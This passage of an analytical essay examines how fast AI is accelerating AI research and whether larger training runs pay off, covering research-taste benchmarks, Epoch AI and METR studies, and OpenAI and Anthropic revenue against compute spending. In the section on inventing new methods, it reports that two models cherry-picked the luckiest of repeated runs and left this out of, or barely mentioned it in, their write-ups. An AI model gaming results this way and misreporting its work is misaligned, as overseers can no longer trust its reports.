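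They then compared how much compute a model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the human ones. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

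The models' final scores didn't speed up in the same way. Relative to the experts' scores, they doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. A model can therefore match an expert with far less computing and still not end up with a much better solution. The saving is still valuable to a developer with scarce chips, but the three-month doubling is weak evidence about whether models will find methods that experts would have missed.

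The experiments were also tiny. At the speed Meta got from its H100s, 40 hours of computing comes to about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, and training Grok 4 took nearly ten million times as many. Choosing well among small experiments helps only if the results carry over to large runs, and *TasteVal* doesn't test whether they do. Its problems also give quick feedback and have answers that are easy to check.

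When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the estimated probability that better research taste alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call the substitution naive, and it assumes that the recent trend will continue and apply to research at leading companies.

### Can AI find new methods?

AI has done worse when it had to invent a method as well as test it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access, and asked them to invent a post-training method that improved on a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention the models had never seen, in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes.

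GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training slower, and the share fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared results after similar training times. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 made no improvement.

Sol and Fable 5 both repeated nearly identical runs and picked the luckiest. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up left them out. People would have to check such work closely, so it would save less labour.

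Newer models did better but still didn't match the human result, although they had probably seen it in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several poor results. So the models struggled both to find a new idea and to carry out a known one. This evidence comes from a single invention, however, and other kinds of research may be easier or harder for AI.

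*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a broader benchmark of 45 research tasks contributed by about 60 AI researchers. An agent starts from a working solution and has up to 12 H100-hours to improve it. Its score is the share of the gap it closes between that solution and the theoretical best. GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% of the gap on average, compared with 24.9% for GPT-6 Astra, released about a month earlier. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training tasks.

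The low score on pre-training matters because that is where developers most need cheaper methods, but the scoring scale may exaggerate the weakness. Some tasks count zero loss as the theoretical best, although scaling laws put the floor above zero. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a perfect method that started from Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 could close only about 13% of the gap to zero. The scores also don't show how well people would have done in the same 12 hours.

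The company Prime Intellect had AI agents work without internet access on the competition to train a small GPT-2 model as fast as possible. None found a fundamentally new method, and their best techniques all resembled published ones. Even so, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models. Better combinations of known methods can still lower the cost of training, since many past efficiency gains were small changes of that kind.

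AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses two case studies to argue that tests with easily checked answers miss much of what research involves. This is also a reason to be cautious about *TasteVal*.

### How much faster is research inside an AI company?

AI can speed up research without doing whole projects alone. Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

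If that is right, AI has raised the pace by about four-fifths in a short time, whereas chip research grew by only about 7% a year. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

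Figures on programming also suggest this. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies more than twice as much effective output per researcher, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and Kwa is partly arguing that an eightfold increase in code doesn't mean an equal increase in research.

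Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex programming tool merged code representing very high effort on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier. Anthropic says that people make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its own work, according to The Decoder. That figure doesn't measure how important those decisions are, and choosing a project's direction may matter more than all the steps that follow.

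These speed-ups help with rising research costs in the short term. If r is 1, tripling efficiency every year requires tripling research every year, which would be hard to sustain for long by hiring people. Doubling research speed once provides less than a year of that growth, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing.

### Dividing research among millions of AI workers

Developers could increase AI's contribution by running more copies of a model, but research output may not grow in proportion to the number of copies. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that progress may depend on how well developers can divide research among millions of AI workers, coordinate them and combine their results. Models of runaway progress usually leave this out.

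If a tenth of a project consists of steps that must be done in sequence, and the rest can be divided among workers without limit, a million workers could finish it at most ten times as fast as one. Experiments are also hard to do in parallel, because the result of one often determines the next. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore measured taste with one experiment at a time. Researchers can use a larger cluster to do more experiments in each round, or a longer run to learn over more rounds.

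Researchers may also duplicate one another's work. As a check on their results, Bloom and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the flow of ideas grows as the number of researchers to the power of three-quarters. Twice as many researchers then produce about 1.7 times as many ideas, and a thousand times as many researchers produce about 180 times as many.

Estimates of r from past progress already include ordinary duplication, because they compare efficiency gains with the research people actually did. But human research grew gradually, and Bloom and colleagues point out that duplication could be worse when research expands quickly. If running millions of AI workers lowered λ from 1 to 0.75, an r of 1.2 would effectively fall to 0.9. With a fixed stock of chips, efficiency would keep improving, but each doubling would take about 8% longer than the one before.

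## Do developers still find larger training runs worth their cost?

A training run that lowers loss only slightly can still pay for itself if customers value the improvement enough. In 2025, OpenAI decided that a larger run wasn't the best use of its resources and trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor. A year later, it trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest run so far. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown at least as fast as their spending on compute, but much of that growth may have come from customers adopting AI rather than from larger runs.

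### How steeply must value rise?

In *Three Observations*, Altman grants that each equal gain in intelligence multiplies the cost of data and of the compute to train and run a model. The case for spending more depends on the value of intelligence rising super-exponentially, which means that each equal gain multiplies the value by a larger factor than the last.

Suppose each step in intelligence triples the cost, while successive steps multiply the value by 2, 3, 4 and 5. After two steps, cost has risen ninefold and value only sixfold, so scaling looks like a poor investment. After four steps, cost has risen 81-fold and value 120-fold. If value had only doubled at each step, as in the earlier toy example, it would have risen 16-fold.

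Task length gives a rough idea of how steeply value has to rise. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, task length grows as compute to the power 0.454. For value to keep pace with compute at a fixed price, it would have to grow as task length to the power 1/0.454, or about 2.2. A model that could do two-hour tasks would then have to be worth 4.6 times as much as one that could do one-hour tasks. That is possible if longer tasks let the model take over whole jobs, but it's a large increase to expect from every doubling of task length.

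The condition is much easier to meet if we count all the sources of progress. Task length has recently grown about tenfold a year, while the cost of a training run has grown 3.5-fold. To keep up with cost, value then has to rise by only about 46% each time task length doubles, so developers' spending as a whole can pay off even if spending on compute alone wouldn't.

In the Forethought essay, Ord suggests that early believers in scaling were impressed because there was so much room to raise spending. A large company could afford runs thousands of times bigger than any before, and a system that could replace more than half of human labour would be worth far more than those runs cost. Ord adds that if financial returns rise more than proportionally with spending, this would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. High fixed costs could also explain it. Few companies make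 advanced chips, for example, and the cost of a new chip factory can keep out small competitors even without increasing returns.

Ord also describes a developer that pays for each run with the profits from the one before. This is a stricter test than whether a run is worth its cost. If the next run costs 3.5 times as much, the current one has to earn 3.5 times its own cost, after paying to serve customers, before the next one begins. A run that earns twice its cost is a good investment, but the developer would still need outside money to fund the next one.

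### Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute

OpenAI had usually increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. OpenAI instead used less than it had for GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and saw this as "a big disaster".

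Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop in training compute to the returns to post-training. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Tripling pre-training would add $400 million, while tripling post-training would add only $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and still match the old performance, so a model that cost $22 million to train could match one that cost $202 million. The tenfold figure is rough and varies between benchmarks.

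OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, but that would have taken longer. Post-training needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and good data, which developers have to design and collect. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something soon, because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model would also be cheaper to run, although Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered.

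OpenAI used a smaller final training run for GPT-5 but spent more on the experiments behind it, so the smaller run doesn't show that developing better models had become cheap. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of OpenAI's projections, that the company's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

OpenAI wasn't alone. For a while, the developers that spent the most on a single run weren't getting the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the largest runs were growing fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat smaller rivals.

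This is good evidence that additional compute had become less useful in pre-training than elsewhere. It is much weaker evidence that larger pre-training runs were no longer worthwhile, because OpenAI was choosing between two uses of scarce compute, and the alternative to pre-training temporarily needed very little compute to produce gains.

### Did GPT-6 reverse the trend?

Epoch AI expected that post-training would not stay cheap to enlarge. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, a stage that began with 1% of pre-training's compute would use as much as pre-training after eight months. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore forecast that OpenAI would use far more compute to train GPT-6 than it had for GPT-5, and probably more than it had for GPT-4.5. It said shortages of good text or of tasks for reinforcement learning might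 prevent this.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later, in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from OpenAI's largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits large investments in pre-training as well as reinforcement learning.

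The compute Astra used depends on how long the run lasted as well as the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Astra used NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, which are about 2.5 times as fast as H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. If both runs kept their chips equally busy, Astra would have passed even the high estimate for GPT-4.5 after 66 days. The forecast that GPT-6 would use more compute was almost certainly right.

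Epoch AI's broader expectation that growth would return to its old rate is harder to confirm. GPT-4.5 and Astra were released about 18 months apart, and fivefold annual growth would mean an 11-fold increase over that time. A 100-day run on 100,000 Blackwell chips would be 1.5 to 7 times as large as GPT-4.5's. Astra could have matched the trend if it trained for much longer, on many more chips or at lower precision.

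It is also not entirely clear which compute to count. Epoch AI had asked whether the compute for a large model should count towards a smaller one that learns from its output. A similar question applies to Astra, since OpenAI used other models to help supervise its training.

Astra's gains over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, vary widely by test. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, OpenAI's own table gives Astra 61.2 and Sol 60.9. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. But Astra scored 41.4% against Sol's 18.1% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 64.6% against 22.4% on a set of scientific computing tasks. A customer who needs professional or scientific computing work done might pay much more for Astra, while one who needs what the index measures has little reason to switch. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the larger training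 run, because OpenAI also changed the training methods.

### Revenue has kept up with compute spending

Sales measure value more directly than benchmarks do. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) compares the two companies' annualised revenue, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. The figures for growth in compute spending come from Epoch AI, and those for OpenAI's planned spending in 2026 come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

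| Company | Annualised revenue, mid-2026 | Earlier annualised revenue | Compute spending, 2026 | Growth in compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | $9 billion (end of 2025) | nearly $40 billion a year (third quarter) | 4× a year |
| OpenAI | over $40 billion | $13 billion (August 2025) | about $50 billion (commitment) | 3× a year |

OpenAI's revenue and compute spending have both roughly tripled in a year, so revenue per dollar of compute has stayed about the same. But the company has committed to spending more on compute in 2026 than a year's revenue at August's rate.

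Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its spending. Fortune (2026) reports preliminary second-quarter revenue of more than $11.5 billion, almost 15 times the $787 million of a year earlier. Compute spending grows about fourfold a year.

The two companies' revenues aren't quite comparable. When customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic records everything they pay, while OpenAI records only its own share. Anthropic also won some of its business from OpenAI, but adding their revenues together keeps that shift from counting as growth. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew another 3.5-fold, from $30 billion to $105 billion, by August 2026.

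If better models caused all of this revenue growth, value would be rising fast enough with capability to keep pace with training costs. Those costs grow 3.5-fold a year, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year, so value has to double about every 7.7 points. Combined revenue doubled about every 6.4 points in 2025.

However, some of the growth comes from diffusion, as more people start using existing models. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving. Growth also comes in bursts. OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million in 2022, reached an annualised $1 billion in 2023 after ChatGPT, and then only tripled in 2024. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a similar threshold in late 2025, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5.

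Value may therefore rise in steps rather than smoothly. A larger run could add very little revenue if it falls just short of the next step, but could pay for several failed runs if it gets there. Developers can't tell from past growth where the next step is or how many remain.

No such curve can continue indefinitely. By You and Bye's deliberately naive calculation, revenue that triples every year would match today's world economy in about six years. If training costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, they would eventually exceed revenue unless AI had greatly enlarged the economy by then.

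### Most compute spending doesn't go on the final run

Developers use compute both to train models and to serve customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. Research and development had a larger share in 2024, when most of the research compute was used for experiments. A final run that cost as much as Grok 4's, about $500 million, would have been less than 6% of the $9 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2025.

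A larger model also costs more to run after training. Producing an answer takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third as many as training. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens will therefore have used as much compute serving customers as it did in training once it has processed 30 trillion tokens for them. Doubling the number of parameters doubles the compute needed for both. Doubling the training data instead raises only the training compute, which is one reason to prefer a smaller model trained for longer when many people will use it.

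The balance between a developer's costs and revenue can change quickly, as it did at Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the company had expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion for training, on revenue of $4.5 billion. The estimate is based on projections The Information reported late that year. Without training, expenses would still have exceeded revenue by about $1.1 billion. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported positive adjusted operating income, a measure of profit that leaves out some costs. It also told investors to expect a profit on the same basis in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026), a blog post about a Financial Times report.

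A company's annual profit is a poor guide to whether its training runs pay. Suppose each run costs 3.5 times as much as the last and earns twice its cost the following year. A developer that spent $1 billion last year earns $2 billion this year and spends $3.5 billion on the next run. It reports a loss of $1.5 billion, even though each run earns twice its cost. If it cancelled the next run, it would report a profit of $2 billion but might give up its best investment.

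Anthropic's move into profit shows that its revenue has caught up with current spending, including spending on unreleased models. If the costs left out of the adjusted figure are small, that is a stronger result than recovering the cost of old runs. But most of the revenue might have come without the last increase in training compute, and we can't tell from company accounts how much would have.

### How long can a developer charge for its lead?

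A developer earns the most from a better model while rivals have nothing as good. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January. Epoch AI has pointed out that a lead this small makes it hard to keep a market advantage without releasing better models or offering something else, such as better integration with customers' software.

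Altman estimates in *Three Observations* that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. If the price falls steadily at that rate and customers buy the same amount, a model that starts out earning $10 billion a year will earn only about $4.3 billion over its lifetime. Altman argues that lower prices lead to much more use, but use would have to grow tenfold a year to keep revenue from falling. Even then, much of the new business could go to whoever sells the same capability most cheaply.

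A lead of four months may still be enough to pay for a final run. At July's rate, Anthropic takes in about $22 billion in four months. If a tenth of that depended on having a better model than its rivals, and half of that tenth remained after the cost of serving customers, the lead would be worth about $1.1 billion. That would pay for two runs like Grok 4's, but not for a year of experiments. If the cost of a run grew 3.5 times a year for two years, to about $6 billion, the lead wouldn't cover it unless the revenue at stake had grown too.

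So far, imitation has reduced revenue less than one might expect from the four-month gap. China's six leading AI firms, several of which give away models close to the frontier, earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Customers evidently pay for more than benchmark performance. Some may distrust Chinese suppliers or have built their software around one company's products, reasons that have little to do with the size of the training run.

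Customers also don't always seem to want the best model. The Financial Times reported in August that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived. Yet Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. If customers are mostly paying for models below the frontier, larger runs explain less of this growth. However, developers can distil a large model into a smaller one, so sales of a cheap model may still depend on an expensive run that few customers use directly.

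Customers may also get less value from AI than their use of it suggests. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and test the result. Developers who sell tokens earn money from the activity whether or not it leads to a release. If customers later judge AI by finished products, they may cut their spending, or pay more only for models that can also do the remaining steps. In the second case, the value curve would be steeper for models that can finish a project and flatter for those that can't.

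### Why developers might invest even if scaling doesn't pay

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after Astra's release that another 400,000 GPUs would come online next, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. This suggests that OpenAI expects to need far more compute, though Huang sells the chips and OpenAI can use them to serve customers as well as to train. Such orders are evidence of what the buyer expects, but they don't prove that scaling works.

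A developer may fund the next run without expecting it to succeed. If it sees a 10% chance that a $10 billion run will produce a system worth $200 billion, the expected value is $20 billion, so the run is worth trying even though it will probably lose money. Ord suggests that the leading companies have a similarly large payoff in mind. They may hope to build systems that can improve themselves, after which the poor returns on earlier runs would hardly matter.

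Competition can also keep spending high after the industry as a whole has stopped benefiting. If two developers equally share a market worth $40 billion a year, a $5 billion run might let either take $10 billion of sales from the other without enlarging the market. Each then has a reason to pay for the run whatever the other does. If both do, each has the same sales as before but has spent $5 billion. GPT-5 is a partial example, because pressure from Anthropic influenced what OpenAI trained and when, but it favoured a smaller run.

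Past success is weaker evidence about the next run than it would be in a business that grew slowly. Suppose each run costs 3.5 times as much as the one before, and every run before the latest earned back twice its cost. If the latest run earned nothing, the profits from all the earlier runs would cover only 40% of the loss.
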